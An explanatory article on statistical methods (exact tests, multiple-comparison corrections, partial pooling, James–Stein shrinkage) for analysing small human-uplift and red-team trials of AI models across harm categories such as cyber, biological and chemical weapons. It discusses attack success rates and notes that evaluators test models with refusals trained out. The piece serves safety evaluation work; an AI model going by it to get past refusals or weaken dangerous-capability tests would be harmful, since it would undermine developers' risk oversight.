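# Partial pooling of sparse red-team results across harm categories

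## Misuse uplift and why each category has so few trials

Partial pooling is a statistical method for estimating several related effects at once. Each estimate draws on both its own data and the data for the others, so an estimate based on only a few people moves toward the common average. Statisticians use it in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, and in cancer trials that test one drug on several tumour types but can find only a few patients with each.

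AI companies, government institutes and outside groups that test whether a model would help someone do harm have a similar shortage of data. They divide misuse into harm categories, such as cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons and fraud, and assess each one separately. A controlled trial in one category may have ten people in each group, sometimes fewer. Partial pooling would let the cyber results inform the estimate for biology, and vice versa. Its use here is open to dispute, because the harms may have little in common and pooling may pull the estimate for the one dangerous category down toward the average.

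### Uplift and the control arm

Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for one, with the AI model than without it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gain in a non-expert's ability that the model brings "relative to public tools alone". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word more loosely, for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. It also points out that "uplift" suggests a gain, whereas a measured effect can be zero or negative. Negative effects are plausible, since a model can mislead the people using it. When Romero-Severson,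 Harvey and colleagues first tried out the task for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the version of ChatGPT they were using repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model (the assisted arm) with people who have only other resources, usually the internet (the control arm). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains this choice of control on its Frontier Red Team page by saying that an AI's usefulness has to be compared with that of the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

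Red-teaming usually has no control arm. Testers attack a model with prompts and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as having drawn out the forbidden behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) doubt that these rates support even the comparisons that testers draw from them. Red-teaming studies often compare rates that rest on different definitions of success, which is like comparing two-year survival in one arm of a drug trial with three-year survival in the other. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a harm rate depends on the model, the attack procedure and the scoring rule together, so changing the procedure changes the rate even when the model is the same. A procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against both safe and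 unsafe models doesn't help a tester distinguish between them.

Even a precise attack success rate does not measure uplift, because it describes what a model does when someone pushes it, not what that person could have done without it. A developer who trains the refusals out of a model will get a high rate whatever the model knows. The study by Gupta and colleagues shows how much the two quantities can differ. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones as expert-level or better. But only the radiological plans met the study's test for material uplift both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an earlier plan. The test required a statistically significant gain over the control arms of at least a tenth of the scoring range.

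A model's skill also doesn't show how much it helps a user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Users often don't get the full benefit of a model's ability, and only a trial with human participants can measure the shortfall.

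### Why the trials are small

Such trials are slow and expensive. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and after checking each registrant's coursework and experience, the team had 527 usable participants. Each spent six hours writing a plan, and a third returned for four more hours to revise theirs with the model, which brought the total to roughly 700 plans. At least four experts graded each plan without knowing who had used the model, and another expert stepped in when the grades differed too much. The trial therefore needed some 2,800 gradings from people with doctoral-level training or long professional experience, who are scarce in this field.

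The tasks have to be long because the harms take many steps, most of which a beginner would get wrong. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that a study in a real laboratory can take months to plan and run. Danger also limits how studies can be designed. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies about the difficulties they faced. Participants may have to make a benign agent instead of the dangerous one, which is an imperfect simulation. Some organisations use only their own employees or people with a security clearance, who may know more than the likely attacker. The interviewees also warned that cost can force evaluators to use samples too small for firm conclusions.

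Models also change quickly, so a trial's results become dated as newer models replace the one it tested. In its September 2026 system card (the safety document that comes with a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the results would probably not change its risk assessment. Other companies have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), one entry in a comparison of seven developers, lists a trial at Anthropic and none at the other six, although OpenAI had run one with 100 participants in 2024.

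The largest laboratory study so far, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed 153 novices for eight weeks. More typical sizes are these:

| Study | Area | People | Time for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Biology, laboratory | 5 assisted, 5 control | About three days |
| Anthropic trial listed by the Future of Life Institute | Biology, planning | 8–10 in each group | Up to two days |
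| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026) | Virology, written protocol | 12 and 10 assisted (two models), 6 control | Up to 16 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology, on a computer | 57 in all | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Four CBRN categories | 35–49 in each of three groups per category | 6 hours, or 10 with revision |

Even the study in the last row, with 527 participants, has only a few dozen in each combination of category and condition.

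The shortage is also uneven. Of the ten earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues tabulate, nine deal wholly or mainly with biology. For chemical weapons, the Anthropic card on Claude Mythos Preview describes red-teaming by two experts and reports no control arm. The later card for Mythos 5.1 describes red-teaming by three chemistry experts, two of whom found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it an uplift score of 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but objected to how much it depended on what may have been fewer than ten experts. With only three raters, and those so divided, an average would be hard to interpret.

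Romero-Severson and colleagues would abandon statistical power as a goal because they think people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. They argue that evaluators would learn more by observing in detail where the AI helps and where it misleads. That is good advice for someone designing safeguards, but a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold still needs an estimate of the effect and some idea of how wrong that estimate might be.

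### From counts to an effect

The simplest outcome is success or failure. In the assisted arm, *a* people succeed and *b* fail, and in the control arm, *c* succeed and *d* fail. On their first attempt at the Los Alamos task, three of five assisted volunteers and one of five controls completed all the steps, so *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *d* = 4.

The risk difference is the assisted success rate minus the control rate, which is 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points. The risk ratio is the assisted rate divided by the control rate, which is 3. The odds ratio is the assisted odds divided by the control odds, where the odds for a success rate *p* are *p*/(1−*p*). The assisted odds are 3/2 and the control odds are 1/4, so the odds ratio is 6. In general, the odds ratio equals *ad*/*bc*.

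Odds are less intuitive than rates, and a reader who takes an odds ratio of 6 to mean "six times as likely" will overstate the result by a factor of two here. Statisticians use odds ratios anyway because they have no upper limit. If half the control arm succeeds, the risk ratio cannot exceed 2 however good the model is, so it is awkward for comparing an easy category with a hard one. But equal odds ratios can stand for quite different amounts of extra harm. An odds ratio of 6 corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 5% to 24%, or from 50% to 86%.

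For calculation, analysts take the natural logarithm. The log odds ratio is 0 when the model makes no difference, and help and hindrance of equal strength lie equally far from 0 on either side. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from one repetition of the trial to the next, has a simple approximate formula:

SE = √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

The smallest count adds the most to the sum under the square root. For Los Alamos, the log odds ratio is 1.79 and the standard error is 1.44, with the single success in the control arm contributing nearly half of that sum. An approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from an odds ratio of 0.35 to one of about 100, so the data are compatible both with a model that hinders novices and with one that greatly improves their odds of success.

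Adding participants improves precision slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many people. With ten people in each arm, the standard error of the log odds ratio is at least 0.89, its value when exactly half of each arm succeeds. Even then, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about a sixth of the estimate to nearly six times the estimate.

The formula fails when any of the four counts is zero. On the first day of the Los Alamos task, all five assisted volunteers and four of the five controls succeeded. This makes *b* = 0, so the odds ratio requires division by zero and the standard error is infinite. The usual fix is to add one half to each count, which here gives a log odds ratio of 1.30 with a standard error of 1.75. However, the estimate can depend heavily on the amount added. If three of ten assisted people and none of ten controls succeed, for example,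 adding one half to each count gives a log odds ratio of 2.28, while adding one tenth gives 3.79.

Evaluators cannot easily avoid the problem through task design, because good tasks make it more likely. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that "very few to zero" people can complete without AI, since a task that most controls finish leaves no room to see uplift. But if a task is hard enough, participants in both arms can fail. With ten people in each arm and no successes, the correction gives a log odds ratio of exactly 0 and a standard error of 2.05. The estimate looks like a finding of no effect, but the standard error is too large to support that conclusion. No successes among ten people is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Larger samples with no successes can also be weak evidence when the event is rare. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful outputs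 barely help to distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from one in two thousand.

### Three ways to combine categories

An evaluator with few trials in several categories can analyse them in three ways. Separate analysis estimates each category's effect from its own trials alone. Complete pooling assumes that all categories share one effect and estimates it from all the trials together. Partial pooling, which lies between these, assumes that the true effects differ but come from a common distribution whose centre and width the data can help to estimate. It moves each category's estimate toward the common average, which is called shrinkage. The amount of shrinkage is calculated from the category's standard error and the between-category spread (τ), which is the standard deviation of the true effects across categories.

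Partial pooling involves borrowing, which means using results from one category to inform the estimate for another. The usual justification is exchangeability, the assumption that, before seeing the data, the evaluator has no reason to think one category's effect is likely to be larger than another's. Formally, the evaluator's joint probability distribution for the true effects stays the same however the category labels are reordered. This is a much weaker assumption than equality, because the effects may differ a great deal as long as the evaluator cannot say in advance which will be the large ones. An evaluator who knows that the developer trained the model heavily on code, and knows nothing comparable about chemistry, has a reason to expect more uplift in cyber, so for that evaluator the categories are not exchangeable as they stand.

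### Five categories with ten people in each arm

The following data are invented. A developer runs a small controlled trial in each of five harm categories and counts how many participants complete a proxy task. Each trial has ten people in each arm, and nobody takes part in more than one trial.

| Category | Assisted successes (of 10) | Control successes (of 10) | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
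|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 7 | 2 | 2.23 | 1.05 | 9.3 (1.2 to 73) |
| Biological | 3 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.05 | 1.7 (0.22 to 13) |
| Chemical | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.0 (0.11 to 8.9) |
| Radiological | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.0 (0.15 to 6.8) |
| Fraud | 4 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 1.6 (0.24 to 9.9) |

Four categories show little or no uplift. In cyber, the model seems to have raised the share of people who can do the task from two in ten to seven in ten, which is a serious problem for the developer if the effect is real. But the approximate interval for cyber only just excludes an odds ratio of 1, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.07. The other intervals are so wide that the biological and fraud trials cannot rule out an effect as large as the cyber estimate.

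Cyber also stands out only because it was picked as the largest of five results after they were seen. Suppose the model helped nobody and 30% of people succeeded in each arm of every category, close to the table's overall 31 successes among 100 people. In a category chosen beforehand, the assisted arm would lead by five or more successes about 1.3% of the time. The chance of such a lead in at least one of the five categories is about 6%, which is small but not negligible for a developer who repeats the trials with every major model. On the other hand, nobody designing these trials would have been very surprised to learn that a language model is better at hacking than at chemistry, so the cyber result could reflect either a real difference or chance.

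## The case for analysing each category separately

An evaluator who wants to know whether the invented model helps hackers can analyse the cyber trial and ignore the other four. The trial randomly assigned the model to ten of its 20 participants, so a large enough gap between the two groups is evidence of uplift, whatever happened in chemistry or fraud. The evaluator doesn't have to judge whether breaking into a network resembles growing a pathogen, or estimate from five noisy results how much the true effects vary between categories.

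Separate analysis is also easier to check, which matters because the developer often runs the trial and would usually prefer a low result. Anyone who has a category's four counts can recompute the result in a minute. A hierarchical model requires further choices, such as the shape of the distribution that the effects come from, which critics can dispute and the developer can adjust. With separate analysis, the evaluator can also state before the trial the test's maximum false-alarm rate in a category where the model makes no difference, and that limit holds whatever is true of the other categories.

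### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Decisions about AI models are also made largely one category at a time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets separate "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biological and chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, with no comparison to earlier tools. An average of results from the two categories would not correspond to either threshold.

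OpenAI is replacing this framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company thought the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing cyber threshold when it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra*. Under the framework's rules, a reassuring result in biology could not have offset that finding.

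Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, also lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger protections. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists one threshold for automating AI research and another for novel biological and chemical weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections for CBRN and cybersecurity.

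The frameworks' categories are broader than those in the five-category example, though. OpenAI and Anthropic put biological and chemical weapons together, and Google adds radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI also says it will prioritise biological evaluations and use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A verdict on chemistry can therefore rest on results from biology, which borrows information across harms without a statistical model. So the frameworks give good reason to analyse cyber separately from biology, but much less reason to separate biology from chemistry.

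### Exact tests and intervals

The approximate formula for the standard error is unreliable with ten people in each arm. Exact methods replace it with counting.

Fisher's exact test assumes that the model made no difference, so the nine people who succeeded in the cyber trial would have succeeded in either arm. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 participants for the assisted arm, and 6,446 of them put at least seven of the nine successful people in that arm. The one-sided *p*-value is therefore 6,446 divided by 184,756, or about 0.035. A two-sided test also counts the allocations that favour the control arm just as strongly, which doubles the *p*-value to 0.07. An evaluator looking for danger has some reason to prefer the one-sided test, provided they choose it before seeing the data. The test requires only random assignment and that one participant's result does not affect another's.

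The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for a single success rate contains every true rate at which the observed count would not be surprising. Seven or more successes in ten attempts would happen about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 35%, as would seven or fewer if it were 93%. The 95% interval for seven successes in ten therefore runs from about 35% to 93%.

| Category | Assisted success rate (exact 95% interval) | Control success rate (exact 95% interval) | One-sided Fisher *p* | *p* corrected for five tests |
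|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 70% (35–93%) | 20% (3–56%) | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| Biological | 30% (7–65%) | 20% (3–56%) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Chemical | 20% (3–56%) | 20% (3–56%) | 0.71 | 1 |
| Radiological | 30% (7–65%) | 30% (7–65%) | 0.69 | 1 |
| Fraud | 40% (12–74%) | 30% (7–65%) | 0.50 | 1 |

When none of *n* people succeeds, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no successes is (1−*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1−*p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 100 people the rule gives 3%, which is almost exactly right. For ten people it gives 30%, somewhat above the exact 26%.

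The rule applies to the success rate in one arm, not to the difference between two. It still limits uplift when all the assisted participants fail, because the risk difference cannot be larger than the assisted success rate. If ten out of ten participants fail with the model, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the model raises the success rate by no more than 26 percentage points. A bound that high offers little reassurance if the task is a proxy for making a weapon.

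### Correcting for five comparisons

If the model helps nobody, five independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each category needs a *p*-value of 0.01 or less. Multiplying each *p*-value by five and keeping the 5% threshold is equivalent. This raises the cyber result from 0.035 to 0.17, so it is no longer significant. Holm's method, a more lenient variant, applies the same threshold to the smallest *p*-value, so it doesn't help here. With two successes among ten controls, nine of the ten assisted participants would have to succeed for the cyber result to be significant. Eight successes would give a *p*-value of 0.0115, slightly above the 0.01 threshold.

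In trials this small, the correction is stricter than it looks. Because counts are whole numbers, Fisher's test usually gives fewer false alarms than its nominal rate allows. If 30% of people succeed in both arms, the 5% test gives a false alarm about 1.9% of the time, and the 1% test about 0.3%. Across five categories, the corrected procedure gives at least one false alarm about 1.3% of the time, although the evaluator was willing to accept 5%. This extra strictness makes the procedure more likely to miss a real effect.

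Whether the evaluator needs to correct for testing several categories depends on which error rate the developer wants to control. For cancer trials, *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* (Kaizer, Zabor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the false-positive rate in each basket from the family-wise rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive anywhere. A developer who decides on safeguards separately for each category could reasonably control only the first, and then cyber passes at 0.035. A developer who wants few false alarms per model release has to control the second, and then cyber fails. Two evaluators with identical counts can therefore reach opposite verdicts, so separate analysis requires judgement even though its arithmetic is simple. The evaluator can express that judgement openly as a single number, fixed before the trial.

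### Cancer trials, one basket at a time

Many oncology basket trials take this approach, applying Simon's two-stage design to each disease separately. In an example from Kaizer and colleagues, a drug is not worth pursuing if its response rate is 10% and is promising if the rate is 30%. The researchers treat 16 patients with one tumour type. If fewer than two respond, they close the basket. Otherwise they continue to 25 patients and count the drug as active in that disease if at least five respond. A drug with a true response rate of 10% fails at the first stage about half the time, which spares nine patients a treatment unlikely to help them. A drug with a true rate of 30% fails at that stage only about 3% of the time.

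Critics call separate analysis wasteful because many baskets never fill. In the trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib, three baskets (breast cancer, ovarian cancer and multiple myeloma) had too few patients for even the first check. SUMMIT, a trial of the drug neratinib, had ten baskets of 4 to 26 patients, and several were still short of their targets at the interim analysis. Under Simon's rule, a basket of four gets no verdict, and its patients contribute nothing to the verdicts on other baskets. *Basket trials in oncology* (Kasim, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 146 such trials and found very little use of methods that borrow information across tumour types, which it calls a missed opportunity. It argues that a later, larger trial may not make up for what researchers lose by analysing the early baskets separately.

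The simulations by Kaizer and colleagues support the complaint about waste, but most of the saving in patients came from checking results more often, which an evaluator can do within a single category. When the drug was useless in all ten simulated baskets, the two-stage design enrolled an average of 20.3 patients per basket. A Bayesian design that checked the results after every patient from the fifth onward, with no borrowing, enrolled 14.8. Adding borrowing reduced this to 13.8.

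The same simulations support the claim about error rates. The team calibrated all the designs to a false-positive rate of about 10% per basket. When the drug worked in two baskets out of ten, one of the borrowing methods had a false-positive rate of 21.6% in the others without interim checks. The two-stage design's rate stays at 9.3% however many of the other baskets respond, because it doesn't use their data. But that rate applies to each basket, so if the drug works in none of the ten, the chance of at least one false positive is about 62%.

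Evaluators of AI models could not adopt Simon's rule unchanged. The early-phase trials that Kasim and colleagues reviewed had no control group, and the two-stage design compares each basket with a fixed response rate from past treatment. Evaluators have no comparable records of how many novices complete a new proxy task without help. If they assumed that 10% would succeed unaided when the true figure was 20%, the 25-person rule above would lead them to declare a useless model harmful 57% of the time. A control arm avoids this problem but doubles the number of participants.

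### OpenAI's 2024 study and the correction

Correction for multiple testing caused a public argument in early 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and the human graders did not know who had used the model.

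On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI ran a one-sided *t*-test, a standard comparison of two averages, for each metric, task and group. Five metrics, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all 50 requires a *p*-value below 0.001, which none of them reached. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, a true effect has to exceed one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of passing such a test. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the team had tested only total accuracy.

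Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the result in the footnote should have been the main finding. In his view, Bonferroni suits a search through many unrelated hypotheses, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He called the result the reverse of *p*-hacking, the practice of trying many tests until one gives a significant result. He also pointed out that on one task, four of 25 experts with the model reached the study's level of concern, compared with one of 25 without it.

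Marcus is right on his main point that fifty equally weighted tests, some on how hard people found the tasks, are a poor way to find out whether a model makes people more accurate. His supporting evidence is weaker. Fisher's test on four against one gives a one-sided *p*-value of 0.17. He also compares the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coins landing tails, a 1-in-32 event, but the same 50 people did every task, so the results are not independent. OpenAI's footnote gives no *p*-value, so readers cannot tell whether the total accuracy result would remain significant after even a mild correction for having two groups and several metrics.

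OpenAI had conceded part of the point in its own report, warning that standard methods are designed to prevent false positives, while for dangerous capabilities a false negative may be much worse. Marcus's remedy, a single test on accuracy over all the tasks, is a kind of pooling. It is easier to defend than pooling cyber with chemistry, since the tasks belong to one field and the same people did them all.

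### "Not significant" and "not enough data"

Readers easily mistake a non-significant result for a finding of safety. One forum summary of the study is titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although its text includes the caveat that the sample was too small to detect small effects. Walsh (2024) criticised the RAND Corporation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for a similar inference. RAND compared the attack plans of 15 small teams, found no significant difference between those with and without a chatbot, and concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. Walsh noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants.

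The five-category example has the same weakness. Suppose a model raises the true success rate in one category from 20% to 50%, which would alarm most developers. With ten people in each arm, Fisher's one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this increase about 25% of the time, or 9% after correction for five categories. Even if the true rates were those seen in the cyber trial, 20% and 70%, the corrected test would miss the effect about two times in three.

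A cautious evaluator can reverse the burden of proof and clear a category only when the upper end of its interval lies below a danger level fixed in advance. This keeps the advantages of separate analysis and avoids treating a lack of data as evidence of safety. But trials of ten would clear almost no categories. In the chemical trial, where the model seemed to make no difference, the interval for the assisted success rate reaches 56%. Even if every assisted participant fails, it takes 59 of them to bring the upper 95% bound below 5%.

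Larger trials would solve the problem, but they would require many more participants. An evaluator needs about 55 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50% after correction. Five categories with two arms each would need about 550 people, slightly more than the 527 whom Gupta and colleagues recruited by inviting over 7,000.

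## The case for partial pooling

Few evaluators can recruit 550 people for every major model, so supporters of partial pooling want to get more out of small trials. They would start by doubting the cyber odds ratio of 9.3, which is probably too large because it is the largest of five noisy results. If the model helped equally in all five categories, the largest estimate would typically overstate the true odds ratio by a factor of about three. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by requiring stronger evidence, but it leaves the estimate at 9.3. Partial pooling lowers that estimate and raises the ones that are probably too low.

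### The shrinkage formula

The usual model has two levels. At the lower level, the trial in category *j* gives an observed effect *y*<sub>*j*</sub> (here a log odds ratio), which varies by chance around the true effect θ<sub>*j*</sub>. The variance *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the square of the trial's standard error. At the upper level, the true effects themselves vary around a common centre μ, with standard deviation τ. In symbols, where N(*m*, *s*²) is a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*²:

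*y*<sub>*j*</sub> ~ N(θ<sub>*j*</sub>, *v*<sub>*j*</sub>)

θ<sub>*j*</sub> ~ N(μ, τ²)

Suppose for the moment that the evaluator knows μ and τ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ<sub>*j*</sub> after the trial is proportional to the product of the two normal densities:

exp[−(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub>)² / 2*v*<sub>*j*</sub>] × exp[−(θ<sub>*j*</sub> − μ)² / 2τ²]

This product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − θ<sub>*j*</sub>)/*v*<sub>*j*</sub> = (θ<sub>*j*</sub> − μ)/τ², and solving for θ<sub>*j*</sub> gives the estimate:

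μ + [τ² / (τ² + *v*<sub>*j*</sub>)] × (*y*<sub>*j*</sub> − μ)

The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the category's own result. Observed effects differ from μ partly because the categories really differ (variance τ²) and partly by chance (variance *v*<sub>*j*</sub>). The fraction is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences, and the formula keeps that share of each result's deviation from μ. The estimate therefore stays close to the observed result when the trial is precise and moves most of the way to μ when it is noisy.

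The evaluator has to estimate μ from the data. Under the model, each result has total variance τ² + *v*<sub>*j*</sub> around μ, so the best estimate is an average of the five results with weights 1/(τ² + *v*<sub>*j*</sub>). Estimating τ from five results is much harder, so the simplest approach is to fix τ at several values and compare the resulting estimates.

For cyber, *y* is 2.23 and *v* is 1.10. If τ is 1, the weighted average of the five log odds ratios is 0.64, and the weight on cyber's own result is 1/(1 + 1.10), or 0.476. The estimate is 0.64 + 0.476 × (2.23 − 0.64) = 1.40, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.0.

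### The five categories at different spreads

The second column of this table converts τ into odds ratios. With τ = 1, for example, 95% of categories have a true odds ratio within a factor of 7.1 of the centre.

| τ | 95% of true odds ratios lie within a factor of | Weight on cyber's own result | Cyber | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | No limit | 100% | 9.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
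| 2 | 50 | 78% | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 48% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 19% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0 (complete pooling) | 1 | 0% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The estimated cyber odds ratio from the same 100 participants can therefore range from 1.9 to 9.3, depending on how much the evaluator thinks harms differ. Analyzing each harm separately amounts to setting τ to infinity. This avoids having to estimate τ, but it is an odd assumption because it implies that an odds ratio of a million in chemistry is as plausible as an odds ratio of two.

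Shrinkage can also raise a low estimate, which is the more cautious direction. At τ = 1, the chemical estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.4, because a model that seems to help hackers, biologists and fraudsters probably helps chemists a little too. An evaluator worried about missing a danger in chemistry has some reason to welcome this increase.

The main advantage of partial pooling is precision. With τ fixed at 1, and allowing for the uncertainty in μ, the 95% interval for the chemical odds ratio narrows from 0.11–8.9 to 0.28–7.2. The cyber interval moves from 1.2–73 to 0.85–19. Each of the five pooled estimates is about as precise as one from a separate trial with 16 to 18 people in each arm, so pooling improves precision about as much as adding 60 to 80 participants in total would. This is useful, but an upper limit of 7.2 is still too high to rule out a large effect in chemistry. The gain also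 depends on τ being close to 1.

More data would reduce the shrinkage. If the cyber trial had 40 people in each arm and the same success rates, its variance would fall to a quarter. With the centre held at 0.64, the weight on cyber's own result would rise from 48% to 78%, and its odds ratio after shrinkage would rise from 4.0 to 6.6. Supporters can fairly say that pooling mostly preserves large effects backed by good evidence, in reply to the complaint that it hides them.

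### A version for small counts

The normal model inherits the weakness of the standard-error formula, which breaks down when nobody in an arm succeeds. Statisticians avoid this by modelling the counts directly. In category *j*, let *a*<sub>*j*</sub> of *n*<sub>*j*</sub> assisted participants and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> of *m*<sub>*j*</sub> controls succeed:

*a*<sub>*j*</sub> ~ Binomial(*n*<sub>*j*</sub>, *p*<sub>*j*</sub>), with logit(*p*<sub>*j*</sub>) = α<sub>*j*</sub> + θ<sub>*j*</sub>

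*c*<sub>*j*</sub> ~ Binomial(*m*<sub>*j*</sub>, *q*<sub>*j*</sub>), with logit(*q*<sub>*j*</sub>) = α<sub>*j*</sub>

θ<sub>*j*</sub> ~ N(μ, τ²)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so θ<sub>*j*</sub> is again the log odds ratio. The term α<sub>*j*</sub> describes how hard the task is without the model. Each category has its own α<sub>*j*</sub> because a fraud task and a virology task may have very different success rates in the control arm. The categories therefore share information about uplift but not about difficulty.

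This version needs no added constants, because an arm with no successes still has a well-defined binomial probability, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Take the earlier example of three successes among ten assisted people and none among ten controls, and suppose that μ is 0.64 and τ is 1. Under the normal model, adding one half to each count gives a pooled odds ratio of 3.0. Adding one tenth gives a much larger odds ratio before pooling, but it also inflates the standard error, which increases the shrinkage and brings the pooled odds ratio down to 2.5. The count model, which conditions on the total number of successes as Fisher's test does, gives a most probable odds ratio of 3.8, so both corrections understate the effect.

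In the five-category example, where no count is zero, the approximation introduces little error. With the same μ and τ, the count model also gives an odds ratio of 4.0 for cyber. The count model has no simple formula, so software has to find the answer numerically, usually by drawing thousands of plausible values for all the unknowns at once. The evaluator must also supply a prior for each unknown, a probability distribution describing what values are plausible before the trial.

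### The James–Stein theorem

The argument so far assumes that true effects come from a common distribution, which a sceptic might reject for harms as different as fraud and radiological weapons. In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved a theorem that does not need this assumption.

James and Stein considered *N* separate quantities, each with one normally distributed estimate, all with the same known variance *v*. They multiplied every estimate by 1 − (*N* − 2)*v*/*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squared estimates. This pulls the estimates toward zero when *S* is large enough to make the factor positive. With at least three quantities, the expected total squared error is smaller than if each estimate were reported unchanged, whatever the true values are. The estimates can also be pulled toward any other point fixed in advance. If the target is the average of the estimates,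 *N* − 3 replaces *N* − 2, *S* becomes the sum of squared deviations from that average, and the theorem requires at least four quantities.

Partial pooling reduces total error because noisy estimates are too spread out. Chance adds *Nv*, on average, to the sum of their squared distances from any fixed point, so they tend to lie farther from it than the true values do. Pulling them toward a fixed target removes some of this excess. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, proves that this lowers the expected total error from *Nv* by the expected value of (*N* − 2)²*v*²/*S*. The reduction is always positive when *N* is at least three, but it becomes tiny when the true values are far from the target, because *S* is then huge and the estimates hardly move.

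*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applies the method to baseball and to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. In the baseball example, the task is to predict 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their averages after 45 turns at bat each. The total squared error of the shrunken estimates was 28% of the error from using each player's own average. Batting results are successes and failures, like the results of an uplift trial, so the example shows that the method can work well even when the data are not exactly normal.

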